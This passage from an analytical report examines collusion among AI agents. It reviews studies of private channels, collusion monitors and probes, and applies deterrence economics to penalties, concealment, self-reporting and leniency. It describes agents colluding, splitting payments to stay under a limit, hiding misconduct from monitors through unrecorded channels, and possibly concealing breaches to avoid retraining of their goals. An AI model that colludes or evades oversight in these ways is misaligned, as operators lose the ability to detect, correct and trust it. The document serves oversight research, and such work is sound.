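The agents may instead have coordinated tacitly, by observing and matching one another's behaviour. Each might have noticed that payments below $1,000 went through immediately, and started making payments of that size. Idowu and colleagues cite simulations in which pricing algorithms learned to charge more than the competitive price without explicit communication. A reviewer looking for tacit coordination has only the pattern of actions as evidence.

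It could also be an honest mistake. One agent might have misread the limit as applying to each payment separately and written this in a shared note, which the others trusted. *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities* (2024) reports that statements invented by agents spread through a simulated community in much this way.

Collusion is coordination among agents towards an aim that their operator did not set and would reject. A shared mistake is not collusion. If several agents avoid a manager because they all read the same incorrect note, for example, the operator can fix the problem by correcting the note. If the agents had agreed to avoid the manager, they might find another way to do so after the correction.

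### Measuring collusion against a known goal

It is hard to tell whether agents colluded without knowing how well they could have done the task honestly. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses tasks in which every outcome can be scored. One task is based on Jira, a program that software teams use to assign work. Each agent represents an engineer whose skills and free hours only that agent knows. The agents discuss the available jobs for several rounds, and then each claims one job or none. The team scores more for completing more jobs and more urgent ones, and less when agents take jobs that suit them badly or when more than one agent claims the same job. In the other tasks, agents arrange meetings, or schedule patients and share supplies between hospitals.

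Computer scientists call this kind of task a distributed constraint optimisation problem. Each agent controls some of the decisions, and each decision has a fixed list of options. Scoring rules give points for combinations of decisions, and the agents are supposed to maximise the total. Because the agents make their choices in a single step, the researchers can change one choice and recalculate the score without running the agents again.

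The basic measure is regret, the gap between the best possible score and the actual one:

regret = F(x\*) − F(x)

Here F is the score the operator wants to maximise, x\* is the best set of choices and x is the set the agents made. If the best division of jobs is worth 100 points and the agents' division is worth 88, the regret is 12. But an honest team that organises itself badly also has regret, so the operator cannot identify collusion from this figure.

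Nakamura and colleagues therefore also calculate each agent's own regret, which is how much more it could have earned by changing only its own choice. They then compare the average regret of the coalition, the agents that might be working together, with that of everyone else. If the average is one point for the coalition and four for the others, the coalition has an advantage of three points.

To compare these actions with the agents' messages, the researchers had GPT-5.4 read the messages and rate the evidence of collusion from 0 to 5 using three sets of questions, then averaged the ratings. Three people also rated 36 of the transcripts. The model's ranking agreed fairly well with theirs on whether collusion had occurred (a rank correlation of 0.67), but less well on whether agents had tried to influence others (0.37) or deceive them (0.42). The researchers found no significant difference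 between the model and an individual human rater, but 36 transcripts are too few to rule out a sizable one.

### What a private channel changed

In the main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues tested 19 models under three conditions. In the first, the control, all the agents used one public channel. In the second, two randomly chosen agents also had a private channel, with no hint that they should collude. In the third, the pair again had a private channel, and the researchers told them to maximise their joint reward.

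| Models out of 19 | Private channel only | Private channel and instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage higher than in the control | 11 | 15 |
| Collusion rating at least 1 point higher than in the control | 2 | 15 |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude in their abstract that most models tend to collude when they have a private channel. The evidence from the agents' actions is weaker than this suggests. With the channel, 11 of 19 models exceeded the control, but about half would do so by chance if the channel had no effect. On average, the channel raised the coalition's advantage by 0.31 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the true effect could be zero. The average collusion rating did rise, by 0.51 points (0.35 to 0.71). In an appendix, the researchers accept that the channel reliably changed what the agents wrote but not what they did.

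Even the messages may not show much collusion. In one example from the uninstructed condition, an agent privately claimed a job that suited it and suggested that its partner take another to avoid duplicating work, which looks like ordinary teamwork. An instructed pair, by contrast, planned to nudge the others into doing the heavy work. The private channel also gave the pair more chances to communicate, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of this from the effect of secrecy.

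One model, GPT-4.1-mini, did gain from its actions. In a test on 50 versions of the task instead of ten, the private channel raised the coalition's advantage by 2.18 points (0.07 to 4.30). The researchers treat this result as exploratory because they picked the model for the large advantage it had already shown.

### When messages and actions disagree

Comparing messages with actions gives four possibilities:

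| | Actions favour the coalition | Actions do not favour it |
|---|---|---|
| **Messages show a plan** | Direct collusion | Attempted collusion |
| **Messages show no plan** | Hidden collusion | No sign of collusion |

Nakamura and colleagues also call attempted collusion "collusion on paper". For example, agents running on the model Kimi-K2-Instruct planned to collude but gained no significant advantage, even when the researchers let them choose first. The agents did not take the better options available to them. A reviewer who read only the messages would overestimate the harm, but the plan still matters to an operator because a more capable model might carry it out.

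Hidden collusion is harder to interpret. The agents may have disguised their messages, used another channel, coordinated tacitly or just been lucky. An operator can test for luck by checking whether the same agents keep their advantage over many tasks, but this would not reveal how they coordinated.

Checking the team's total output is not enough either. In the hospital task, coalitions that included the agent in charge of supplies usually gained an advantage when they pursued their own reward, while the team's overall regret stayed normal. Nakamura and colleagues recommend watching such powerful agents more closely.

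The most encouraging result for logging comes from an auditing test in which the researchers told agents to collude on 40 versions of the Jira task, with and without an AI monitor that read their private channel. When the monitor found the coalition dividing up jobs, it reported this on the public channel, naming the agents and citing the messages. With the monitor, the coalition's average advantage fell from 3.80 points to 0.42, a drop of 3.38 (0.71 to 6.06). This monitor had an easier job than most real monitors because it didn't have to find the private channel and could read all of it.

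An operator would also struggle to calculate coalition advantage for everyday work, because few real tasks have a complete scoring rule and the method requires knowing which agents belong to the coalition.

### When the discussion reveals little

In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) tested monitors that could not read the private channel. Committees of three to eight agents discussed two options for four rounds and then voted. In 1,000 of these discussions, the researchers secretly told some members to push the option the evidence did not support.

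In 57 per cent of those attempts, no colluder argued for that option in public before the vote. The best detector that Mohsin and Rahman could build from members' public positions caught only 5 per cent of attempts at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. Two AI models that read the whole discussion caught 10 and 25 per cent. Both were fairly small, so a stronger model might do better. Most of the silent attempts also failed to sway the vote, so missing them did less harm than one might infer from these figures.

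*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) proposed supplementing transcript reading with probes, which examine a model's internal activity. Its probes separated colluding groups from honest ones almost perfectly. Mohsin and Rahman trained a probe that caught 86 per cent of attempts, but found that it mostly recognised agents that had received the secret instruction, whether or not they followed it.

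The researchers discovered this by including agents that received the same instruction as the colluders but refused it. The probe could almost always tell colluders from refusers while the instruction was in the agents' input. When the researchers removed the instruction, the probe ranked the colluder above the refuser in only 61 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A probe trained on agents' own decisions caught 45 per cent of attempts. An operator that relied on these probes might accuse an agent that had refused a bad suggestion.

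*Beyond the Transcript* (2026) combines a search for unusual internal states with an estimate of how much one agent influences another's actions. In simulated auctions with up to 100 bidders, all running on the same model, its monitor ranked a colluding case above an honest one at least 92 per cent of the time. Watching the cartel's scheduled exchanges meant monitoring the equivalent of about 20 of the 9,900 possible sender-recipient pairs. An operator that did not know who was in the cartel would have to search far more widely.

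Agents can also influence one another secretly without colluding. Fukui (2026), in *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, ran 365 sessions, each with five agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some teams had a visible leader, some had no leader, and some had a coordinator that edited messages without the others knowing it existed. In 125 sessions, the agents reviewed a software specification with three planted errors. Every team found at least one, so this result did not show which teams had a hidden coordinator.

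The agents' private writing did differ. In separate sessions about an ethical dilemma, hidden coordinators in teams with detailed ethical instructions devoted 44 per cent of their actions to private monologue, compared with 11 per cent for the agents they directed. This suggests that a full log could distinguish teams whose output looks the same. The evidence is weak, though, because the private writing and the error counts came from different tasks. Fukui also counted errors by keyword search, which wrongly flagged errors in all 60 error-free specifications. Much of the data already existed when Fukui registered the hypotheses, so the study was only partly preregistered.

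### How group size affects the chance of detection

If participants leave evidence in their transcripts, random sampling is more likely to expose a large group than a small one. Suppose an operator reviews a share s of all transcripts, and its reviewer has a recall of r. The review then catches any given participant with a probability of s × r, and catches at least one of m participants with a probability of

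1 − (1 − s × r)ᵐ

With 1 per cent of transcripts sampled, this gives:

| Participants | Recall of 100% | Recall of 50% | Recall of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0% | 1.5% | 0.15% |
| 30 | 26% | 14% | 1.5% |
| 300 | 95% | 78% | 14% |
| 1,200 | Over 99.9% | 99.8% | 45% |

By this calculation, even a modest review would almost certainly have found the board that about 1,200 agents used in July. But OpenAI's misalignment monitors were off for those runs, so s was effectively zero.

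The formula assumes that every participant's transcript shows the scheme. None of the transcripts of the three $900 payments shows it, so recall is zero for each one and reading more transcripts separately does not help. The same is true if the agents plan on a channel the operator does not record.

It also assumes that the samples are independent and that the reviewer's mistakes are too. Suppose a reviewer has an even chance of understanding a certain scheme. If it fails in one transcript, it will probably fail in all the others too. If so, the chance of detection cannot exceed 50 per cent, however many agents take part, whereas the table gives 99.8 per cent for 1,200 agents.

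Independence also fails if the operator samples whole jobs and reads every transcript from each. If three colluders work on the same job, a 1 per cent sample of jobs has a 1 per cent chance of including them, while a 1 per cent sample of individual transcripts has a 3 per cent chance of including at least one of their transcripts. But sampling jobs is much better for detecting a scheme that shows only when someone reads the transcripts together, because a 1 per cent sample of individual transcripts would include all three $900 payments only one time in a million (0.01³).

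For a known risk such as split payments, the operator can avoid sampling. A simple program could add up all the payments on each invoice and flag any total above the limit.

### Tracing who started, joined or only read

Once a reviewer has found one participant, an investigator can look for the others by drawing a communication graph. Each agent is a point, and each message is an arrow from the sender to the recipient. The graph should also include shared files, with an arrow from each agent that writes to a file to that file, and an arrow from the file to each agent that reads it. Without shared files, the graph would have left out the July message board.

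Suppose the log for the $2,700 invoice contains these entries:

| Time | Agent | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | A | Writes a note suggesting payments below $1,000 |
| 9:04 | A | Pays $900 |
| 9:10 | B | Reads the note |
| 9:12 | B | Pays $900 |
| 9:15 | C | Reads the note |
| 9:20 | D | Reads the note and continues with other work |
| 9:25 | C | Pays $900 |

Agent A seems to have started the scheme. B and C seem to have joined it, and D seems only to have read about it. The investigator should still check each conclusion, because A may have copied the idea from an email and C may have planned its payment before it opened the note. C's earlier reasoning might show whether it did. If the log recorded writing but not reading, the investigator could not tell D from an agent that never saw the note.

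The graph should also show which agents delegated work to which. Kelly, in *Multi-Agent Orchestration*, points out that delegation is easy to record when it happens and almost impossible to reconstruct later. Kelly's company, Waxell, sells software for recording it, but the advice is sound.

Attribution becomes harder when agents do not know who is influencing them. In Fukui's study, the hidden coordinator's edits reached the other agents as a system notice that "Team policy has been updated". An investigator who read only those agents' transcripts would blame the system. The log therefore needs to identify the real author of each message, even if the recipient cannot see who wrote it.

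An honest agent can also look guilty by repeating another agent's lie. In another experiment, Nakamura and colleagues had colluding agents repeatedly claim that a colleague was away all week. As the number of colluders grew, other agents generally became more likely to believe the claim. When the researchers gave every agent a reliable record of the colleague's availability, acceptance of the claim fell from 8 cases in 40 to none. An investigator should check what information each agent had at the time before treating a false statement as evidence of collusion.

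Agents can share misconduct without sending each other any messages to trace. Copies of the same model, for example, may all split payments because they learned the habit in training. Idowu and colleagues consider it extraordinarily difficult to establish which part of a model's training produced a collusive result.

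## When penalties for concealment deter

Once an investigator knows which agents took part in a scheme, the operator has to decide what to do with them and whether that would deter others. The economics essay *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time and resources on something else. On this view, criminals have the same basic motivation as other people but different costs and benefits. An operator can reason about AI agents in the same way by counting as a gain whatever their training has led them to pursue, such as a high score on a task.

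### When hiding pays

The model uses six quantities. The amounts are in the same unit, such as points of reward. Honest work has a value of zero, so the gain is what misconduct adds.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| g | The agent's gain from misconduct | 10 |
| p | The chance of catching the agent if it acts openly | 0.4 |
| q | The chance of catching it if it hides the act | 0.05 |
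| c | The agent's cost of hiding | 1 |
| F | The penalty for the act | 50 |
| H | The extra penalty for hiding it | 0 |

On average, the agent's payoffs are:

open misconduct = g − pF

hidden misconduct = g − c − q(F + H)

The operator deters open misconduct if pF is greater than g, and hidden misconduct if c + q(F + H) is greater than g. An agent that misbehaves will prefer to hide it if c + q(F + H) is less than pF.

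With the example values, open misconduct yields 10 − 0.4 × 50, a loss of 10 points. Hidden misconduct yields 10 − 1 − 0.05 × 50, a gain of 6.5 points. The penalty therefore deters the agent from open misconduct but not from hidden misconduct. The operator would see little open misconduct in its logs and might conclude that the penalty was working.

The operator can make hidden misconduct unprofitable by changing any one of three quantities and leaving the others as they are:

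| Change | Calculation | Required value |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise hiding | 1 + 0.05 × (50 + H) > 10 | H above 130 |
| Find more hidden acts | 1 + q × 50 > 10 | q above 0.18 |
| Make hiding more expensive | c + 0.05 × 50 > 10 | c above 7.5 |

A penalty for hiding works only through the chance of finding what the agent hid, because the model multiplies H by q. As q falls, the H needed for deterrence rises quickly:

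| Chance of finding a hidden act | H needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 40 |
| 5% | 130 |
| 1% | 850 |
| 0.5% | 1,750 |
| 0.1% | 8,950 |

If an operator reviews a random 1 per cent of transcripts, and its reviewer recognises half of the misconduct in them, the chance of detection, q, is 0.5 per cent for an agent acting alone. To deter concealment, the penalty for hiding would then need to be 35 times as large as the penalty for the act. If the agents use a channel that nobody records, q may be zero, in which case no penalty is large enough.

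An agent responds to the chance of detection it expects, which may differ from the real chance. In July, OpenAI's agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts when no such scorer existed. An operator could exploit such mistakes by exaggerating its monitoring, but agents that discovered this would have less reason to believe its next warning.

### Limits on what the extra penalty can do

Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, points out that a penalty for hiding cannot deter an offence more strongly than the penalty for committing it openly, because the offender can always choose not to hide. In the example, the expected penalty for open misconduct is 20 points. An agent that would gain 25 from misconduct would come out five points ahead by acting openly, however large H was. The operator would still benefit, because it would catch 40 per cent of these acts instead of 5 per cent.

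Getting such an agent to act openly requires a larger H than deterring the agent in the original example. The agent loses more by hiding than by acting openly only when 1 + 0.05 × (50 + H) exceeds 20, which requires an H above 330. An H of 200 is more than enough to deter an agent with a gain of 10. But at that level, an agent with a gain of 15 would lose five points by misbehaving openly and gain 1.5 by hiding, so it would still hide. If an operator underestimates what its agents stand to gain, all of their misconduct can therefore end up hidden.

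Mistaken accusations weaken the deterrent further. Sanchirico notes that deterrence depends on the difference between the penalties that an offender and an innocent person expect. Suppose the operator wrongly penalises 1 per cent of honest agents for hidden misconduct, perhaps because they accidentally left a step out of a report. An honest agent's expected penalty is then 0.01 × (F + H). To deter hidden misconduct, (0.05 − 0.01) × (F + H) must exceed nine, so H has to rise from 130 to 175. If the operator were as likely to penalise an honest agent as a dishonest one, no value of H would deter anyone.

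### How larger penalties encourage better hiding

Severe penalties appeal to anyone who pays for enforcement, because catching offenders takes police and courts, or reviewers and computing power, while raising a fine costs very little. Becker showed that if offenders care only about the average outcome, society loses least by making the chance of conviction very small and the fine very large. He also explained why people with judicial experience often think that certainty deters more than severity. In his model, raising the chance of conviction by a given percentage deters more than raising the penalty by the same percentage only if offenders like risk.

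The highest possible fine is not necessarily the best when offenders can spend resources on avoiding capture, as Malik (1990) found in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*. Becker had treated the chance of conviction as something the authorities choose, rather than something offenders can also reduce. On that assumption, rare reviews and enormous penalties seem to be the best policy for an agent trained to maximise its average score, because such an agent should be roughly indifferent to risk.

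Suppose the agent in the example can also hide its misconduct more thoroughly, in which case it loses four points instead of one but cuts the chance of detection from 5 to 1 per cent. The table compares the agent's expected loss from each method, including the penalty, when H is zero.

| F | Ordinary hiding | Thorough hiding | Agent's choice | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.5 | 4.5 | Ordinary | 5% |
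| 100 | 6 | 5 | Thorough | 1% |
| 180 | 10 | 5.8 | Thorough | 1% |
| 600 | 31 | 10 | Thorough | 1% |

If the operator doubles F from 50 to 100, the agent switches to thorough hiding, and the operator catches a fifth as many cases as before. The agent still benefits from the misconduct, by five points on average. An F above 180 would deter the agent if only the ordinary method were available, but F has to exceed 600 when the agent can also hide thoroughly.

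Raising F increases the advantage of hiding over openness even with the ordinary method. The advantage is 0.35F − 1, or 16.5 points when F is 50 and 34 when F is 100.

Jensen, Kvaloy and colleagues (2013) found that a higher fine can lead to a worse offence, because it encourages offenders to invest in hiding, and a more serious crime may become profitable once they are hard to catch. Making fines rise more steeply with the seriousness of the offence has the intended effect, but raising all fines may not. An operator should therefore not respond to every breach with the same maximum penalty, since it gives an agent that has already incurred it no reason to stop.

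*Detection avoidance and deterrence* (2008) extends Malik's approach and finds that the maximum fine is still best for society if offenders' efforts to hide respond more to the frequency of penalties than to their severity. But in the same model, harsher policies can lead to fewer arrests and sometimes more crime. An operator that judged such a policy by the number of agents it caught could therefore badly misjudge its effect.

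### Hiding the concealment

The agent escapes the extra penalty H, as it escapes F, if nobody discovers what it did. If the agent can hide its actions thoroughly, the required H rises from 130 to 550. Sanchirico argues that a penalty for covering up an offence gives offenders a reason to cover up the cover-up. For example, a heavy penalty for altering tool results to conceal a breach might stop some agents, but the rest would have more reason to disguise the commands they used to make the change.

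In theory, the law could punish each further layer of concealment more severely than the one before. Sanchirico considers this unworkable because courts could hardly tell the layers apart, and offenders would want to make that harder. He found that US federal sentencing guidelines did roughly the opposite, with lower penalties for the further layers.

Agents may also switch to methods of hiding that the operator cannot penalise. *(Non)Regulable Avoidance and the Perils of Punishment* concludes that penalising some methods does not necessarily reduce hiding overall or deter the original offence. Suppose an agent can either falsify a tool result or discuss its plans on an unrecorded channel, and the operator makes falsification unprofitable by raising H to 140 for that method. If using the channel lowers the agent's payoff by three points and leaves a 4 per cent chance of a 50-point penalty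 for the act alone, the expected loss is 3 + 0.04 × 50, or five points. The misconduct still brings a net gain of five points, and the evidence is now outside the log.

For these reasons, Sanchirico would keep penalties for concealment but rely more on making efforts to hide less productive. An independent record that the agent cannot reach does this, because more work gains the agent nothing. Requiring the agent to falsify two records instead of one only makes hiding more difficult, and the agent may simply do twice the work. Raising c above 7.5 deters the agent in the original example because that agent cannot vary how much effort it puts into hiding. An agent that can might respond to a higher c by trying harder.

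Sanchirico suggests exploiting how hard it is for conspirators to trust one another. Destroying documents is less useful when employees secretly keep copies to trade with prosecutors. An operator can get a similar effect, even if no agent is disloyal to the others, by recording each message separately at the sender, the recipient and the messaging service.

Another suggestion is that avoiding a written record makes misconduct harder to plan. People write things down to help them remember and coordinate, and agents that reason in writing may rely on it in the same way. If so, they could plan misconduct less well when they try to leave no trace. Hiding would then have a built-in disadvantage, though it would shrink if models became better at reasoning without writing anything down.

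Tabbach (2010), in *The Social Desirability of Punishment Avoidance*, argues that the law should sometimes encourage offenders' efforts to hide, because the burden of hiding is itself a kind of punishment and can replace more expensive ones such as prison. The argument is less persuasive for AI agents because the operator pays for the computing power they use to hide. It also leaves out how much an operator benefits from learning about a fault soon enough to correct it.

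### Lower penalties for agents that report themselves

An operator can also reduce the penalty for agents that report their own violations. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, identify two advantages of letting offenders report themselves. The authorities save money because they do not have to detect those who report, and offenders face a certain penalty rather than an uncertain one.

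The discount for self-reporting must be large enough that an agent loses less by reporting than by hiding. Sanchirico discusses a proposal by the economist Robert Innes to set the penalty for self-reporting slightly below what the offender would otherwise expect to lose. In the original example, an agent that hides expects to lose 3.5 points, one from the effort and 2.5 from the risk of being caught, so it would report itself only if the penalty were below 3.5. But then an agent that misbehaved and confessed would come out more than 6.5 points ahead, so the operator would learn about the misconduct without deterring it.

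Self-reporting and the penalty for hiding therefore work best together. If the operator sets H at 330, a hidden breach brings an average penalty of 20 points, and the operator can set the penalty for a reported breach at 15. An agent that stands to gain 10 points from misbehaving would not misbehave. An agent that stands to gain 18 would misbehave and report it, because it would come out three points ahead. It would lose two points on average if it hid the breach or acted openly without reporting it.

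The operator still has to check that reports are true. Idowu and colleagues recommend some random audits as well as audits prompted by suspicion, because agents might otherwise learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny. In the original example, auditing a random 19 per cent of runs would be enough to deter hidden misconduct if the auditor never missed anything. A predictable schedule would fail at the same audit rate because an agent could wait for a run that would not be audited.

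In a more general analysis from 1989, Mookherjee and Png studied how a principal, such as a tax authority or an insurer, should check what people report about themselves. They found that the best audits are random and that the principal should reward people whose reports prove true under audit. An operator can therefore use audits both to expose bad agents and to give agents a reason to report honestly when the truth is unwelcome.

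### Leniency for the first to confess

Competition authorities use self-reporting against cartels, groups of firms that secretly agree to fix prices or divide up a market. Typically, the first member to confess and provide evidence escapes punishment, while later ones get smaller reductions or none. In 2016, the European Commission fined a group of truck manufacturers €2.93 billion. According to Idowu and colleagues, MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel, while Volvo/Renault, Daimler and Iveco received reductions that depended on when and how much they cooperated.

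Leniency for the first agent to report makes silence riskier for each member, because another member may report. Suppose two agents each gain 10 points from misconduct and lose one point by hiding it. The operator has a 5 per cent chance of discovering them, and each would then face a combined penalty of 100 points. If both stay silent, each can expect to gain four points. An agent that reports first escapes the penalty but gives up its gain, so it loses only the one point it spent on hiding. Its partner ends up with −91.

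If the agents trust each other completely, they do better by staying silent. If one thinks the other will report with probability r, its expected payoff from silence falls to 4 − 95r, and reporting becomes the better choice once r exceeds 5.3 per cent. In a larger group, much less distrust of each partner is enough. With ten partners, each independently 1 per cent likely to report, the chance that at least one reports is almost 10 per cent.

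The effect of leniency on real cartels is difficult to measure because nobody can count the cartels that remain hidden. Confessions could rise because the policy exposes more cartels or because more cartels exist. Miller (2009) therefore modelled how discoveries should change over time and compared the model with 20 years of US cases. He inferred that the leniency programme introduced in 1993 had improved both detection and deterrence. This is useful evidence for the approach, but it depends on the model and uses only discovered cartels. Idowu and colleagues also cite research on US financial regulation suggesting that paying insiders a share of the fines can substantially increase the number of good tips.

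Idowu and colleagues propose a similar race for AI agents. The first agent to break from the scheme and hand over the relevant logs would receive immunity, and agents that reported later would receive less leniency. They also suggest adding agents whose main purpose is to report others. Some would take part in the work and earn a bounty for each confirmed report, while others would only watch. A third kind would disturb the environment to test whether suspicious coordination continued.

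In 2023, Banerjee proposed one version for programs that set prices. It guarantees the income of the first program to cut its price below the collusive level, but pays only if the others then cut theirs to punish it. In theory, the guarantee gives every program an incentive to cut first, so prices return to the competitive level and the guarantee never has to be paid.

Idowu and colleagues acknowledge difficulties with their proposals, which are conceptual and untested. Agents might file false reports against competitors or punish those that report. If immunity were too generous, agents might take turns misbehaving and confessing. In the two-agent example, letting the reporter keep its gain would make reporting worth nine points. An agent would then do better by reporting than by staying silent, even if it fully trusted the other agent, but it would also be rewarded for its original misconduct.

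Another worry is that AI agents' reports may be hard to verify. Good logs would help, because the operator could require each report to identify the entries that support it, and checking a few entries is far less work for a reviewer than searching for the scheme. But agents may also collude without representing what they are doing as wrong, and then they would have nothing to confess. An agent that reports only breaches defined in its instructions might never mention a harmful arrangement that the instructions don't cover.

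Copies of the same model pose a further problem for leniency. Given the same information, they may tend to make the same decision, so they may have little of the distrust that breaks up cartels. They might also care more about their shared success than about which of them is penalised. The July agents' silence is weak evidence of how well leniency would work, because nobody had offered it to them.

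### What can serve as a penalty for an agent

The calculations so far assume that an agent can lose 50 or 130 points. A person can lose money or liberty, but an AI agent may have nothing comparable. To deter an agent, a penalty has to affect something the agent pursues, and the agent must either anticipate the penalty or have learned from it. The penalty should also outlast the run and apply to copies of the agent, or a fresh copy can repeat the misconduct unpunished.

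| Penalty | Can the agent anticipate it? | Does it outlast the run? | Do copies share it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termination | Yes, if it knows the rule | No | No |
| Lost permissions | Yes, if it knows the rule | Only if linked to a lasting identity | Only if the operator applies it to them |
| Lower reward in training | It need not, because training changes the model | Yes | Yes, if made from the updated model |
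| Exclusion from a market | Yes, if it values future trade | Only if linked to a lasting identity | Only if the ban covers the model or operator |
| Retraining after misconduct | Possibly | Yes | Yes, if made from the retrained model |

*Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) distinguishes deterrence from incapacitation, which prevents an offender from doing further harm. Shutting down an agent incapacitates that copy, but the deterrent effect on the next agent depends on whether that agent knows about the rule and has anything to lose by breaking it.

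Removing permissions is a more flexible penalty. Idowu and colleagues suggest removing tools and communication channels, blocking access to shared memory, or limiting how far ahead an agent can plan. They also describe milder forms of exclusion, such as confining an agent to low-value work under closer supervision before banning it. These measures could be stricter for more serious breaches, which Jensen and colleagues' result supports. But they have to be tied to a lasting identity, or an agent that is reset or slightly modified would start with a clean record. An operator running its own agents can link permissions to the underlying model and track its versions. A market with agents from many companies cannot do this unless the companies cooperate, so it may have to penalise the companies instead.

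Unlike a threat, a lower reward in training changes the agent's behaviour directly, so the agent does not need to know about the penalty or fear it. The deterrence model still applies, but it predicts which habits training will strengthen. With the original example values, 95 in 100 hidden acts would score nine points and the other five would score −41, for an average of 6.5. If honest work scored zero, training would tend to teach the agent to hide its actions.

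Training also makes rare, severe penalties less attractive than they look in Becker's model. Suppose a model hides misconduct in one run in 1,000 and the reviewer catches 5 per cent of such runs. Only one run in 20,000 would contain a penalty, so a training programme with a few thousand runs would probably include none, however large H was. More frequent detection gives the model more examples to learn from, even if the average penalty stays the same.

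Idowu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Chica and colleagues (2024) trained simple pricing programs that learned to collude without communicating. The researchers then penalised a program whenever its price rose above the market average. As the penalty increased, collusion fell sharply and almost disappeared. The result supports the idea that penalties in training can work, but the programs' prices were visible, so the researchers could apply the penalty without finding anything hidden. The experiment did not test how language models respond when they can conceal their conduct.

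Retraining a model after misconduct changes every copy later made from it, but not the copies already running the old version. Retraining may also give an agent a reason to hide misconduct. If the agent prefers to keep its current goals and expects the operator to train them away, it stands to lose more from discovery than the stated penalty. An agent without that preference would have no reason to treat retraining as a loss, although the operator would still benefit from the correction.

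Any of these penalties can also discourage useful behaviour. Idowu and colleagues warn that agents facing harsh penalties for coordination might stop cooperating even when it is legitimate. A penalty for incomplete reports could encourage agents to report every trivial detail, making serious problems harder to find.

### Agents with little to lose

An agent near the end of its budget of time or computing power is hard to deter, even with accurate detection, because the operator has little left to take away. Suppose a terminated agent loses the points it would have earned in the rest of its run. With 100 steps left, each worth half a point, it would lose 50 points, the same as F in the original example. With four steps left, it would lose only two. Open misconduct would then yield 10 − 0.4 × 2, or 9.2 points, so the agent would have no need to hide it.

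An operator can reduce this problem by withholding the reward until a reviewer has examined the run. Sanchirico cites a similar proposal by Cooter and Emmons, in which witnesses would put up a bond and lose it if their testimony later proved false. An agent's score could serve as the bond. This would preserve the threat of a penalty at the end of a run, but only for agents that expect a score worth losing.

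Disqualification is a weaker deterrent for an agent that expects to fail, because it has little or no score to lose. Suppose a task is worth 10 points and the only penalty for detected cheating is a score of zero. If the operator detects hidden cheating 5 per cent of the time and the agent loses one point by hiding it, a cheating agent can expect 0.95 × 10 − 1, or 8.5 points. An agent with a 90 per cent chance of solving the task honestly can expect nine points, so it does better by not cheating. If its chance is below 85 per cent, it does better by cheating. To deter an agent with no chance of solving the task honestly, the operator would have to detect hidden cheating more than 90 per cent of the time.

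Many of the agents in the July incident were probably in this position. A separate penalty for concealment would have deterred them only if it took away something beyond the task score. Even such a penalty might not deter an agent that values the success of others. If one agent risks a 50-point penalty to find a method worth 10 points to each of 20 others, those others could gain 200 points in total.

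If the operator rewards agents for honestly reporting that they cannot complete a task, an agent that expects to fail has something to lose by hiding misconduct. In the original example, where the penalty is 50 points, hidden misconduct earns 6.5 points, so a reward of seven for an honest report would be enough. But an agent with less than a 70 per cent chance of solving the task would then do better to give up at once. To discourage this, the operator could mix in tasks it knows to be solvable and withhold the reward from agents that declare them impossible. Such reports would be harder to judge on tasks that no model had ever solved, like some of those in ExploitGym.

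## How AI models respond to penalties and to being watched

The deterrence model assumes that an agent weighs what it could gain from misconduct against what it expects to lose. Whether AI models do this depends partly on how they encounter the penalty. An operator can describe the penalty in an agent's instructions, so the agent can consider it while working. A developer can apply the penalty in training, which changes the model itself. A model may also act differently because it believes someone is watching, even if nobody has mentioned a penalty. Each effect needs separate evidence, because a model that ignores a written warning might still learn from a penalty in training.

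### Instructions and sanctions in a simulated market

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested announced sanctions on agents that ran competing firms. Each simulated market had two firms that could make the same two products. In every round, each firm chose how much of each product to make, up to 100 units in total, and a product's price fell as total output rose. Economists call this a Cournot market. The researchers told the agents to maximise long-run profit. The agents could see past quantities, prices and profits, and could keep notes between rounds, but could not message each other.

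Firms can collude without exchanging messages by dividing the market between them. In an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024), which Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set out to replicate, the price of each product in dollars is 100 minus half the total quantity of that product. One firm can make product A for $40 a unit and product B for $50, and the other firm has the opposite costs. If each firm produces whatever earns it the most given the other's output, both products sell for about $63 and each firm earns about $1,444 a round. If each makes only the product it can make for $40, both products sell for $70 and each firm earns $1,800 a round, about $356 more, at the customers' expense.

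The researchers compared three regimes, with 90 runs of each:

- **No governance.** The agents received only the instruction to make a profit.
- **Written rules.** The instructions also prohibited collusion, including specialising in one product while leaving the other to a competitor. They warned that the firm's decisions "may be monitored", but breaking the rules had no consequences.
- **Sanctions.** A program checked the public market data for signs of collusion and could warn, fine or suspend a firm. Fines started at 35 per cent of a round's profit and could rise to all of it. In every round, each firm received a notice of its own status, the other firm's status, and how to return to good standing.

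Under the sanctions regime, the program also kept a log of every case and penalty. The researchers scored each run from 0 to 4 by how far specialisation and market concentration exceeded the levels expected of competing firms.

| Regime | Average collusion score | Strong or severe collusion | Severe collusion | Average total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No governance | 3.1 | 71.1% | 50.0% | $79,829 |
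| Written rules | 3.0 | 68.9% | 44.4% | $76,711 |
| Sanctions | 1.8 | 24.4% | 5.6% | $66,815 |

Written rules made no reliable difference. Severe collusion fell from 50 to 44.4 per cent with the rules, but with 90 runs in each group, chance could easily account for that. For one of the three models, GPT-5 Mini, the average score was higher with the rules (3.60) than without them (2.93). Sanctions, by contrast, lowered the average score for all six combinations of models the researchers tried.

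The deterrence model would predict this. In the example above, the lowest fine on a profit of $1,800 would be $630, which makes market division unprofitable if the program catches it at least 57 per cent of the time. The program should catch it more often than that when the evidence is public.

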